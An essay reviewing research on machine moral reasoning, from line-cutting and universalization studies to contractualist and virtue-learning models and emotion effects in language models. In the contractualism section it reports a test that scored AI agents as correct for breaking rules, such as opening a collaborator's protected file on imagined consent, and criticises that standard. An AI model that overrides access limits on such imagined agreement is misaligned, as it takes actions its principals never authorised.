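In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied what such judgments depend on. They wrote 25 scenarios about people who want to cut in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. In one, a customer eating soup at the deli has dropped his spoon and wants another. In others, a customer wants tap water, wants to buy a soda, or is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check.

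Each participant read the scenarios for one place and said whether cutting in line was acceptable in each. Participants estimated, from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off cutting would leave the person who cut, the first, middle and last people in line, and the whole line combined. They also judged how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line.

Acceptance of cutting in line varied by degrees across scenarios. A rule such as "never cut in line" would have produced uniformly low acceptance, and "cut only if you don't want what the line is for" would have split the scenarios into two groups. Participants accepted cutting less often when they expected it to do more harm. Acceptance correlated most strongly with their answers about what would happen if everyone did it. The benefit to the person who cut had no detectable influence, which is surprising because the diabetic's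 need seems to be the whole reason to let her through.

These are correlations, so the verdicts may have partly shaped the estimates. Half of the participants gave their estimates first and half their verdicts, and the order made no detectable difference in any scenario. Awad and colleagues suggest that people make such estimates when they reach a verdict, even without being asked. But the result would look the same if people first decided that the customer with the spoon was in the right and then played down the harm to the people in line.

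The researchers then designed a way to represent these judgments in a machine. They started from conditional preference networks, which record preferences that depend on circumstances. For example, John never lets anyone cut in at the airport, but elsewhere he lets people in if he is on time and refuses if he is late. An ordinary network of this kind has no place for the estimates that people make along the way. The extended version, called a SEP-net, has three layers, for scenarios, evaluations and preferences:

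```
place, reason ---> estimated effects ---> acceptable to cut?
      |                                          ^
      `------------------------------------------'
```

The lower arrow represents a fast judgment, in which a fact about the scenario directly settles the matter. The upper path represents slower thinking, in which a person first estimates the effects. This resembles dual-process theory, except that the slow path includes asking what everyone could agree to as well as adding up benefits.

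Awad and colleagues drew the lower arrow because acceptance of cutting in line was different at the airport than in the other two places. But the reasons for cutting also differed between places (nobody at the deli had a flight to catch, for example), and those reasons may explain the difference in acceptance.

A SEP-net also needs a table that gives the preferred verdict for every combination of the facts it depends on. If a designer sorted each of seven estimates into four levels, the table would have 4⁷ = 16,384 rows, far more than answers from 301 people could fill reliably. A weighted sum would need only seven weights. The study shows which arrows to draw, but not how well the finished network would predict a new person's verdict.

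### What if everyone did that?

Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it did it. The idea is best known from Kant's moral philosophy. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) turned universalization into a formula and tested it on what they call threshold problems, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do.

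The words "who wanted to" are important. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming a dentist isn't wrong, because few people want to. The model therefore compares a world in which nobody does the act with one in which all the interested people do. If *U*(*n*) is the total utility when *n* people act and *n*ᵢ is the number who are interested, then

*P*(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*ᵢ)) + β))

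Here τ sets how strongly the difference in utility affects the verdict, and β makes people more or less strict in general.

Suppose that 20 people fish in a lake that can sustain five users of a powerful new hook. Each user gains 1 unit as long as the fish survive. If more than five people use the hook, the fish die out and all 20 people lose 1 unit. John wants to use it, and he knows that nobody else will. With τ = 1 and β = 0, the probability of finding this acceptable is

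three people want to use the hook: 1 / (1 + e^(0 − 3)) = 0.95

twenty people want to use the hook: 1 / (1 + e^(0 + 20)) ≈ 0

John's act has the same actual effect in both cases. A model that used only that effect would compare *U*(0) = 0 with *U*(1) = 1 and give 0.73 both times.

In the first experiment with this kind of story, 76 percent of participants accepted John's use of the hook when none of the other vacationers wanted it. Only 44 percent did when all the others wanted it but held back because they were worried about the fish. Participants may have taken this restraint as a sign of a local norm, so in the next experiment the others were always interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing, and only the lake differed. John's act was accepted by 51 percent of participants when the fish would die out if more than five people used the hook, and by 93 percent when any number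 could use it safely.

Another experiment tested whose losses matter. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. He would lose nothing if the fish died, but acceptance still fell from 71 to 42 percent when the people who fished there wanted the oil too. Participants therefore considered more than whether John's plan would defeat itself, which is the question in some versions of Kant's test.

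Universalization seems to be a minority strategy, even in cases chosen to elicit it. Levine and colleagues asked the same people to judge John's act with six different numbers of interested users. Of these people, 55 percent always accepted the act, 18 percent always rejected it, and 27 percent changed their answers, mostly at the point where the fish population would begin to suffer. In the first story they heard, children aged 4 to 11 also accepted the act less often when others wanted to do it, but nearly 80 percent of those who heard two stories gave the same answer to both. The researchers excluded about 40 percent of the adults in the main experiments for failing control questions, so the results describe people who accepted some rather artificial premises.

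A program that used the formula would need a description of the act to universalize. "Everyone may use the hook" and "everyone named John may use the hook" both fit what John does, but only the first threatens the fish. Levine and colleagues leave open how to choose between such descriptions. The same choice arises at the elevator, where "urgent deliveries may go first" would have very different results from "robots may go first".

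Universalization also applies more literally to machines than to people. If a hospital runs 50 copies of the same program, every copy will cut in line in the same circumstances, so the answer to "What if everyone did that?" predicts what will happen.

### Approximating an agreement

Universalization is close to asking which rule everyone could accept, and *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, classifies it as contractualist reasoning. Contractualism is the view that an act is right if it fits terms that those affected would or could agree to. Levine, Chater and colleagues built a broader psychological theory on this idea in *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024). They propose that the ideal solution to a conflict is the agreement rational bargainers would reach, and that people use shortcuts to approximate it because they can't negotiate over everything.

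Such an agreement need not produce the greatest total benefit. Suppose Ann and Ben must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Ben. Giving all ten to Ben produces the largest total, $20, but Ann has no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer in economics, instead maximizes the product of their gains. If Ann gets *x* tokens, the product is *x* × 2(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* = 5. Ann then gains $5 and Ben gains $10. The total is only $15, but both are better off than they would be without an agreement.

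Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to machines in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They arrange the shortcuts in a grid, where methods use fewer resources and become less accurate from left to right and from top to bottom.

| What people settle | Actual bargaining | Imagined bargaining | Stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | The people affected negotiate | Simulate their negotiation | Follow a precedent |
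| How much each person's welfare counts | Health bodies agree on weights | Work out what weights an act would imply | Apply agreed weights |
| A rule | A legislature debates it | Universalization | Follow the rule |

On this theory, following rules and adding up outcomes are both ways to approximate what people would agree to. The theory also explains when to make exceptions to a rule. A town bans noise after 10 p.m. because most neighbors would agree to the ban on most nights. If every neighbor has accepted an invitation to a New Year's Eve party, that reason no longer applies, and an agent that understood it could permit the music.

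To choose a method *m*, the agent compares the expected product of everyone's gains with the cost of using the method, such as computing time:

value of *m* = expected product of gains − cost of *m*

Suppose that following a rule gives a product of 5 and takes 1 unit of effort, while imagined bargaining gives 12 and takes 10. Subtracting the effort leaves 4 for the rule and 2 for bargaining, so the rule is better. If bargaining would give 50, it would leave 40, so the extra thought is worthwhile when the rule fits badly and the stakes are high.

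The formula needs repair before anyone programs it, because its answer can depend on the units used to measure gains and costs. With units half as large, the costs double but the product of two people's gains quadruples. The first comparison becomes 20 − 2 = 18 for the rule and 48 − 20 = 28 for bargaining, which reverses the choice. The problem comes from subtracting a cost from the product, which Nash's own solution does not do. Levine and colleagues present the formula as just one way to make the theory precise.

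They also tested whether language models could choose between two of the methods. They developed the test using stories in which a stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbor's property. In the easy cases, he would get less than $20 for serious damage, such as breaking all the windows. In the hard ones, he would get more than a million dollars for something trivial, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn, and both neighbors could benefit. The main test had 240 similar cases about AI agents, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a collaborator who can't be reached.

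The four models, which included DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, did almost perfectly on the hard cases when told to simulate a negotiation, but this also produced their longest answers. When told to apply rules, they gave much shorter answers and did badly on the hard cases. When they were asked to choose a method first, their answers fell between these two in both length and accuracy. They mostly chose rules for the easy cases and chose negotiation more often for the hard ones.

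This shows that a prompt can make a model put more effort into unusual cases. It is weak evidence that the model judges better, because the researchers wrote the answer key, using mutual benefit as the standard. In every hard case, the correct answer was to break the rule. The bargaining prompt told models to aim for mutual benefit and disregard other moral ideas, so it nearly told them how their answers would be scored. Imagined consent is also a risky basis for action. The collaborator might well agree to let the agent open the file, but an agent that may break a rule whenever it can imagine the owner agreeing can justify breaking rules too easily.

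The 2024 article drew 27 published commentaries. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, objects that the theory cannot easily explain many ordinary moral judgments, including those about animals and people not yet born, neither of whom can take part in a bargain. Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which method people use. The fishing experiments seem to support this, since people facing the same story responded so differently.

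*Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) replies to the commentaries, accepts that they clarify the theory's limitations, and uses them to revise it. The original article had already said that the theory does not cover every part of moral thinking, and it acknowledged a common intuition that people with no bargaining power still have basic rights. This is a fair defense of a psychological theory, but it leaves a serious gap for someone designing a machine. The designer could let someone speak for animals in the imagined negotiation, but would need a reason from outside the theory to do so.

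Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, raise the more basic problem that the same account of shortcuts works with other ideals, such as global consequentialism, which judges acts, rules and motives alike by their consequences. The 2025 paper similarly concedes in a footnote that a utilitarian ideal would also have an accurate but demanding method and might need easier approximations. So people's and machines' need for shortcuts does not show which ideal the shortcuts should approximate.

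### Looking widely or looking far ahead

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, choose a different ideal, which is to maximize total welfare over all future time, with later welfare counting somewhat less. An agent with limited resources falls short of this in two ways. Its breadth, *b*, is the number of people or groups it distinguishes plus the number of relationships between them. Its depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences. In the simplest version of the model, an agent with a computing budget *B* must satisfy

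α*b* + β*bH*^*p* ≤ *B*

The first term is the computation needed to represent the situation, and the second is the computation needed to work out what happens next. α and β scale the two terms, and *p* sets how quickly the second term grows with depth. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 100, the condition becomes *b*(1 + *H*) ≤ 100. Doubling the breadth from 10 to 20 then reduces the maximum depth from 9 to 4.

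Counting relationships makes the trade-off severe. Five people who all affect one another have ten relationships, so *b* = 15 and the agent can look five steps ahead. Ten such people have 45 relationships, so *b* = 55 and the agent can't look ahead at all.

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with not looking far enough using an invented online network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links the two pairs. Each person's level of polarization starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. At each step, people move toward the levels of those they are connected to. A moderator can sanction some of them once, at the start. A sanction cuts a person's polarization to 0.2 and their influence to a tenth, but it also causes resentment, which pushes their polarization back up and fades by only 5 percent per step. Welfare is negative and falls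 as people become more polarized or as their levels move further from those of the people they are connected to.

The table shows total welfare for two possible sanctions, so the number closer to zero is better.

| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| All | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

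A moderator who looks only two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, which is the worse choice in the long run. (By the paper's own definition, looking two steps ahead should cover the start and both later steps, but the printed figures leave out the second. Including it gives −0.372 and −0.177, so the choice is the same.)

In the model's equations, sanctioning the connector initially raises welfare from −0.105 to −0.025. By the second step, welfare is lower with the wider sanction than without it (−0.109 compared with −0.093), but the early gain still outweighs this loss in the total. The reversal comes later, as the connector's resentment continues to spread to both sides of the network.

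Regret measures what the agent loses by choosing with limited resources. It is the long-run welfare of the best act minus that of the chosen act, here −0.634 − (−0.955), or about 0.32. Too little breadth can cause the same loss. If the moderator groups the extremists with the connector, it must sanction all of them or none, and looking further ahead doesn't make the better option available. Grouping only the two extremists causes no loss, because the best act treats them alike.

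The example shows that an agent with the right values can still act badly because it considered too little. But it assumes that the agent knows exactly how welfare works, how polarization spreads and how resentment fades. Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers behind these effects themselves and did not test the model on people, AI systems or a real platform. If resentment faded faster, the wider sanction could turn out better. In practice, a moderator's uncertainty about such facts would grow with each step it looked ahead, so looking further could make its choices worse.

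Kanwal and colleagues also describe ethical theories as different ways to allocate limited computing power. Utilitarianism considers many people in moderate depth, contractualism considers a few people's objections in great depth, and virtue ethics relies on trained habits without looking ahead. They call these descriptions caricatures, and suggest that people who share the same values may disagree because they allocate their effort differently. That is plausible for some disagreements, but a contractualist who refuses to sacrifice Ann's share for a larger total would still refuse with more computing power. *Resource-rational contractualism* treats adding up welfare as a shortcut to agreement, while *Bounded Morality* treats contractualism as a shortcut to the greatest welfare, so they cannot both be right about the ideal.

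### Problems too large to solve exactly

The budget formula leaves out the work of comparing plans. With two possible acts at each step, there are 2⁹ = 512 plans for nine steps and over a billion for 30. Stenseke (2023) studied this kind of growth in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. Passamonti (2024) writes in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that Stenseke used the huge number of possible combinations to show that moral problems are mathematically intractable, meaning that solving them exactly would take impractically long.

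Related difficulties arise before an agent begins to plan. Stenseke cites Shimony's 1994 proof that finding the most probable state of a belief network is NP-hard. A belief network is a set of uncertain facts linked by probabilities, such as whether the visitor has fainted, whether she is asleep and whether she would respond to a voice. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a manageable time as the problems grow.

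Such results concern the worst case. Awad and colleagues note that finding the best outcome in a conditional preference network is also NP-hard in general, but is easy if the preferences do not depend on one another in a circle. A designer can often avoid the problem by limiting which preferences depend on others, or by accepting a good answer instead of the best one.

Intractability is no reason to think that people can do what machines can't. A doctor cannot compare a billion treatment plans either. People still make moral judgments, so moral judgment cannot require an exact solution to every such problem.

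### Does practical wisdom rule machines out?

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons argue that machine learning cannot produce good judgment in hard cases, however much computing power is available. Aristotle distinguished good habits from *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that a machine could acquire good habits and behave like a "nice teenager", but they think it could not acquire practical wisdom.

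Groff and Symons begin by claiming that a trained system can act only on patterns in its examples or on rules. Suppose its training has taught it to be honest and kind, and it must decide whether to tell a hurtful truth. Something has to determine which value comes first in this case. If more training examples do so, something must determine when to follow those examples, and so on. A wise person can simply judge the case. They hold that no rule, however long, could replace this ability, because the right act depends on the particulars.

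One of Groff and Symons's examples is a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums but has a chance to fulfill a lifelong wish to see the band Primus. Some people would forgive him for going, but Groff and Symons expect a machine to insist, as a teenager might, that a promise is a promise.

They wrote with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 in mind, and their claim already looks doubtful as a prediction about behavior. In the first vignette experiment by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, language models' answers weighed competing considerations and recommended actions about as well as the best human answers did. A network doesn't need a separate set of examples to rank its values, since training on whole cases can teach it how much each consideration matters in combination with the others. Guarini's small network learned something like this.

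Groff and Symons could reply that this is still habit, however sophisticated, and that it will fail in cases unlike any in the training data. That is a reasonable worry about any particular system, and testers can look for such failures, but it doesn't show that every possible system must fail.

The argument also casts doubt on human judgment. People learn when kindness matters more than honesty from a limited number of experiences, and someone could ask how they know which experience to follow. Groff and Symons avoid this conclusion by giving wise people practical wisdom "by stipulation". They defend this difference between people and programs with a view of nature on which some powers, including wisdom, do not consist of regular sequences of events. If that view is correct, people may have an ability that no program can have. But if human thought depends on regular processes in the brain,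 the argument either rules out human wisdom too or fails. It therefore gives anyone who does not already accept its metaphysics little reason to doubt machine judgment.

### Does the halting problem?

Passamonti's own argument comes from the mathematics of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

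Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned three commitments from data: destroy military targets, minimize collateral damage and respect international law. After the drone decides to strike an airbase, civilians gather nearby. It must reconsider, but its calculation might never end, and the drone would then carry out the strike by default. Because of the halting problem, no checking program could guarantee in advance that the drone will reach a new decision. Passamonti concludes that machines that learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents, because a moral agent must be able to decide in time in every circumstance.

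Turing's theorem does not support this conclusion. It rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but it is often possible to prove that a particular program will finish. A designer can also guarantee it:

```
set the action to "abort the strike"
run the moral program for at most two seconds
if it gives an answer in that time, use that answer
carry out the action
```

As long as the computer works, this program always reaches its last line, whatever happens inside the moral program. The timer in the LIDA model of deliberation serves the same purpose. Choosing a default can be a moral decision, though Passamonti might object that falling back on one is not. A commander who orders a pilot to hold fire when in doubt has made a moral decision, and so has a designer who chooses "abort" as the default for the same reason.

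People don't meet the argument's standard either. Passamonti says that a human operator would always reach a decision, even if it was to carry on, but gives no evidence. Some people freeze, and others deliberate too long. Nobody can prove in advance that a particular officer will decide within two seconds, yet we don't conclude that officers are incapable of moral judgment.

One real danger in the drone example is that the strike goes ahead unless the machine decides otherwise. The designer can remove this danger by requiring a completed decision before any harmful act. But a time limit guarantees only that the drone will do something, and the moral program could still approve the strike within two seconds for bad reasons.

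## Modelling elevation and learning from admired people

The man who missed his job interview to stay with the collapsed visitor did more than duty required. A program that only sorts acts into permissible and wrong would classify his act the same way as that of a passerby who called a nurse and walked on. People respond to the two very differently, and seeing someone like him can change how they behave afterward. A designer might want a machine to predict that response, or to have a similar one so that it can learn from the people around it.

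### Elevation in people

Haidt (2003), in *Elevation and the positive psychology of morality*, took the word "elevation" from a 1771 letter by Thomas Jefferson. Jefferson recommended fiction because even an imagined act of charity makes us feel "a strong desire in ourselves of doing charitable and grateful acts also". According to Haidt, people feel elevation when they see or hear about an act of virtue, such as generosity, loyalty or courage. They often feel warmth or tingling in the chest, become more optimistic about humanity, and want to help others and become better people. Haidt regards elevation as the opposite of the disgust people feel at cruelty.

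His early evidence came from small studies of what people said they felt. Students who recalled seeing humanity's "better nature", or who watched a video about Mother Teresa, reported these feelings and motives more often than students in comparison groups. In an Indian village, six of the eight people he interviewed described witnessing a good deed, and all six reported at least some signs of elevation. People in Japan gave similar accounts, including one about a gang member who gave his train seat to an elderly person. But the interviewers asked directly about good deeds and bodily feelings, which may have encouraged some of the answers.

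Algoe and Haidt, in *Witnessing excellence in action*, distinguish elevation from admiration, a word they reserve for the response to skill or talent, such as what people feel when they watch a surgeon perform a difficult operation. In their studies, which used memories, videos and diaries, elevation made people want to help others, while admiration made them want to improve themselves. Gratitude, which people feel when someone helps them, made them want a closer relationship with that person.

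Admiration, like elevation, can lead to helping, so the two are hard to distinguish by behavior alone. The paper *Elevation, an emotion for prosocial contagion, is experienced more strongly by those with greater expectations of the cooperativeness of others* connects admiration with learning from experts. An apprentice who does chores for a skilled craftsman, for example, may be doing them in exchange for lessons.

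In 2010, three psychologists published a direct test of whether elevation leads to helping. Each of 36 female students at the University of Plymouth watched a clip of ocean wildlife, a British comedy, or musicians thanking the teachers who had mentored them. The experimenter then pretended that a computer file would not open and told the student she could leave with full credit. As the student got up, the experimenter asked whether she would work on a dull questionnaire of 85 arithmetic problems for another study. She could stop at any time.

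Students who had seen the musicians worked for 40.6 minutes on average, compared with 23.7 after the comedy and 19.9 after the wildlife film. Students who reported stronger elevation tended to help for longer (r = 0.49), while happiness and amusement did not reliably predict helping. The students were not simply copying what they had seen, since doing arithmetic is unlike mentoring a young musician. But the results come from only 32 women, after the researchers excluded four who had become suspicious, so the true size of the effect is very uncertain.

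The students might also have helped because the teachers' example made them feel inferior. In *Elevation puts moral values into action*, Roper reports an experiment in which elevation increased helping even after participants had a chance to affirm their own values, which should protect their self-image.

There is much more evidence that seeing someone help makes people help others, but most of it does not isolate the effect of elevation. *Prosocial modeling*, a meta-analysis of 88 studies with 25,354 participants, found a standardized effect of 0.45. If helping follows a normal distribution, the average person who has just seen someone help will be more helpful than about 67 percent of people who haven't. The effect was larger when the helper received a reward, which suggests that some participants had learned that helping is rewarded. Researchers in New Zealand showed 182 young children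 clips of either kindness or talent and found no difference in how much the children helped afterward.

### The parts of elevation

*Effects of Moral Elevation on Children's Implicit and Explicit Prosociality* divides elevation into recognition of moral beauty, a change in thinking, and a stronger motivation to help. A program could roughly replicate these by recognizing that an act went beyond duty, appraising it positively, and becoming more likely to act similarly.

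No tested computational model of elevation itself seems to exist. The closest work is a word list for finding emotions in text, a logic of admiration with one small demonstration, and a simulation of agents that copy one another. Studies of emotion in language models address a different question. The planning agents that anticipate pride and self-reproach don't model elevation either, because those emotions concern the agent's own acts.

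Even psychology gives a designer little guidance on what elevation should lead a robot to do. *Moral Elevation and Economic Games* noted in 2019 that nobody had systematically studied which kinds of helping result from elevation. A robot's designer would have to decide whether seeing the man in the corridor should make the robot wait longer with patients, share its battery charger or do something else.

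### Recognizing an act beyond duty

An act goes beyond duty if it benefits someone else, requires a sacrifice from the person who does it, and would not have been wrong to leave undone. The man's decision to stay meets all three conditions. A nurse on duty who stayed with the visitor for just as long would only have been doing her job. To tell the two cases apart, a program has to judge the alternative, which was to call for help and then leave. That would have been permissible for the man but probably not for the nurse.

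Existing text tools mostly detect whether a writer expresses an emotion. Ji and Raney (2020), in *Developing and validating the self-transcendent emotion dictionary for text analysis*, made a list of words that suggest awe, admiration, elevation, gratitude, hope or inspiration. They collected 783 words and phrases from dictionaries, popular talks and survey answers, then removed those that fitted badly or that people rarely used, leaving 351 entries. A standard program counts how many words in a text match each category.

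Ji and Raney validated the list in three steps. First, 82 students rated how well the words fitted their categories. Ji and Raney then used the list to analyze essays people had written about the different emotions. Finally, they applied it to nearly 4,000 *New York Times* articles that human coders had judged inspirational or not. They describe the results as acceptable to reasonable, but the test on news articles measured how well the list detects inspiring writing in general rather than elevation specifically.

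Counting words can badly overestimate or underestimate the elevation in a text. In the first version of the list, the entries for elevation included "uplift\*" and "touch\*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. The sentence "The uplifting final touchdown touched every fan" has three matches in seven words, or 43 percent. "He knelt beside her, phoned the employer and stayed" has none. The list also put "selfless\*" and "charit\*" under gratitude and "bravery" under admiration, so a plain report of a virtuous act could count toward the wrong emotion. Ji and Raney acknowledge that word counts miss context and irony.

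Newer classifiers learn from labeled examples and can use context, but they can learn only the labels people give them. GoEmotions, a widely used 2020 set of emotion labels for short texts, includes admiration and gratitude but not elevation. A language model can read the sentence about the phone call and explain what the man gave up. A researcher could test whether the model recognizes acts beyond duty by changing one fact, such as whether the person who stays is a visitor or the nurse on duty, and checking whether the answer changes.

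### Admiration in logic

*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019) defines both the appraisal and the learning that follows. It starts from Linda Zagzebski's theory that people learn moral words from moral exemplars, whose conduct they admire. Someone can use the word "water" correctly without knowing its chemistry, as long as they know which stuff it refers to. In the same way, on this theory, a child can learn what honesty is by noticing and studying honest people. "Admiration" here means a response to good acts, not to skill.

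The logic first gives every event a utility. An event can bring some states of the world into being and end others. Its utility is the value of the states it starts minus the value of those it ends, added up over a fixed number of future moments:

utility of event = Σ (value of states started − value of states ended)

An agent *a* admires an act by another agent *b* if *a* is pleased and believes that *b* did the act earlier and that its utility is positive. The logic treats being pleased as a basic term and does not explain where the pleasure comes from.

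Suppose the robot looks three moments ahead. Having company is worth 2 per moment to the visitor, and being on the way to his interview is worth 1 per moment to the man. When he stays, he starts the first state and ends the second, so

utility of staying = 3 × (2 − 1) = 3

The result is positive, so a robot that was pleased would admire him. But the definition doesn't test whether an act goes beyond duty, so the robot would also admire someone for holding a door, if that was worth even 0.1.

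The man's sacrifice also lowers the utility of his action in this calculation. If the interview had been worth 3 per moment, the utility would be 3 × (2 − 3) = −3, and the robot would not admire him. People may think he should have gone to such an important interview, but many would be more moved by the larger sacrifice. A designer could fix this by scoring the benefit to others separately from the loss to the person who acts. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave open where the utilities should come from.

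### From three acts to a trait

An agent becomes an exemplar for a learner who has admired that agent at least *n* times. Suppose *n* is 3, and the robot sees the man stay with the visitor, then with a lost child, and later with a confused patient. If it admires him each time, he becomes an exemplar. The robot then looks for his traits, which are actions he performs in several situations of the same kind. It can find one with anti-unification, a method that keeps what several expressions have in common and replaces the differences with a variable:

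```
needsHelp(visitor)  ->  staysWith(man, visitor)
needsHelp(child)    ->  staysWith(man, child)
needsHelp(patient)  ->  staysWith(man, patient)
-----------------------------------------------
needsHelp(x)        ->  staysWith(man, x)
```

The robot adopts the trait by putting itself in the man's place. From then on, whenever someone needs help, it stays with that person.

Three examples are enough because someone has already described the scenes in matching terms. As with MoralDM, that person has done most of the moral perception before the program starts. If the robot had recorded that the man "knelt beside" the visitor, "talked to" the child and "walked with" the patient, the method could only infer that he did something to each of them.

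Govindarajulu and colleagues demonstrated the learning step in a simulated marketplace. A seller truthfully says that one item is new and another is old. A second agent watches and learns to state what it believes about an item when doing so has positive utility. When asked about a third item, the agent correctly reports that it is old. The program took 3.6 seconds to prove that the agent would do this. But the researchers told the program that the seller was an exemplar, so the demonstration did not test whether an agent guided by admiration would choose good people to learn from.

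### Copying an admired person's faults

A learner adopts any trait it believes an exemplar has, including traits unrelated to the acts it admired. If a robot admired a man and saw him leave his car in the ambulance bay on three visits, it would learn to park there too. Famous people pose a similar danger, since someone who admires a famous donor's generosity may also copy the donor's rudeness to staff.

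A trait can also be good in the exemplar and bad in the learner. The man was free to give up his own interview, but the robot is carrying a drug for a patient upstairs. The rule it learned doesn't account for this patient, because none of the three scenes included one like it. If the robot follows the rule, it will stay with the visitor even after a nurse arrives, and the patient will go without the drug.

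The definitions do little to prevent such mistakes. A person counts as virtuous if enough agents regard that person as an exemplar, so a popular fraudster could qualify. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a virtue as a trait shared by enough virtuous agents, but their printed formula leaves out "virtuous", so it would make any sufficiently common habit a virtue. A designer could let the robot adopt only the traits shown in the acts it admired, and then check each new rule against the robot's existing duties, but that check requires the kind of moral judgment that learning from exemplars was supposed to provide.

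Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, cites a related objection by Bauer, who argues that a machine that learns by imitation will be only as virtuous as the people it imitates, and may ignore widely accepted rules. Stenseke thinks this is not always true, since a student can have better judgment than the teacher, and people can learn from bad examples what to avoid. The logic of exemplars can't do either because it only copies.

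### Virtuous agents on five islands

Stenseke's agents learn mainly from the results of their actions. In the general design, one neural network classifies a situation and passes it to the network for the relevant virtue, which chooses an action. Another network classifies the outcome, and a reward system scores it. If the score goes up, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action.

Stenseke tested a simplified version in BridgeWorld, a simulation with 100 agents that live on a central island and cross bridges to find food. They can starve, or fall into the water and drown. Each agent has separate values between −1 and 1 for courage, generosity and honesty. Courage determines whether it tries to rescue others, generosity whether it shares food with beggars, and honesty whether it tells the truth about where food is.

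Courage shows how the simulation works. When an agent falls in, the simulation draws a stream level *s* at random between −1 and 1. Another agent attempts a rescue only if its courage is greater than *s*. The attempt fails with probability (1 + *s*) / 2, and then both agents drown. The expected number of deaths is therefore

attempted rescue: 2 × (1 + *s*) / 2 = 1 + *s*

no attempt by anyone: 1

A rescue attempt saves lives on average only when *s* is below zero. At *s* = 0.5, an attempt leads to 1.5 deaths on average. The best level of courage for the group is therefore about zero, halfway between the extremes, much as Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and recklessness.

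Stenseke gave the agents different goals and also let some of them copy exemplars. Each agent was paired at random with another and copied its virtues if the two had the same goal and the other agent had achieved it better. Each version ran ten times for 1,000 rounds.

| Goal | Death rate without copying | Death rate with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Protect oneself | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Earn praise and avoid blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
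| A mix of selfish and selfless goals | 1.84 | 1.80 |
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not tested |

Copying the most successful agent raised the selfish agents' death rate by 34 percent. The most successful selfish agent is the one that has most consistently refused to help, so copying it spreads that behaviour. Copying helped slightly when the goal was already good, but it can't correct a bad goal because the exemplar is chosen for its success at that goal.

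The agents that sought praise did only about 10 percent better than those that learned nothing. Others praised them for attempting rescues and sharing food, no matter how dangerous the rescue was or how little food they had left, so they learned to be reckless. Any machine that learns from what people find moving could develop the same problem, because stories of heroic sacrifice seldom mention the rescuers who drowned without saving anyone.

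The simulation also falls well short of modelling elevation. An agent copies its randomly chosen partner if the partner has a higher score, without appraising what the partner did. An agent that drowns while saving another is replaced and can never become an exemplar, though people often admire such sacrifices most. Each situation involves only one virtue, so the agents never face a conflict between, say, honesty and generosity. Stenseke also notes that death rates don't measure other values, such as equality and respect.

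### Emotional framing in language models

Language models could in principle respond to a story of great goodness in a way that resembles elevation. The nearest recent experiment, reported in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026), measured whether adding an emotion to the description of an act changed the model's verdict, not whether models respond to goodness in this way.

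The study used 4,678 disputed situations from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion from a list of 12 and wrote a new version of the sentence with each. For example, one version read "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and the other began "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The table shows the average change in rating from the original.

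| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make acts seem more acceptable and negative emotions make them seem less acceptable. Only four of the seven models showed both effects, and the effects on the two strongest models were small.

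Ratings depended on the particular emotion as well as on whether it was positive. Compassion raised ratings most reliably, and anger and disgust tended to lower them. Remorse usually raised them, while relief and pride sometimes lowered them. In situations where most people agree about the norm, for example, remorse raised Qwen3 30B's ratings by 1.79 points, and relief lowered Gemini's by 0.44.

In another test, the models rated claims such as "I am justified in expecting my boyfriend to take me to dinner", followed by a good or bad reason. Adding a negative emotion reversed the ranking of the reasonable and unreasonable claims in 20 percent of groups for Llama 3.1 8B and 3 percent for GPT-5.1.

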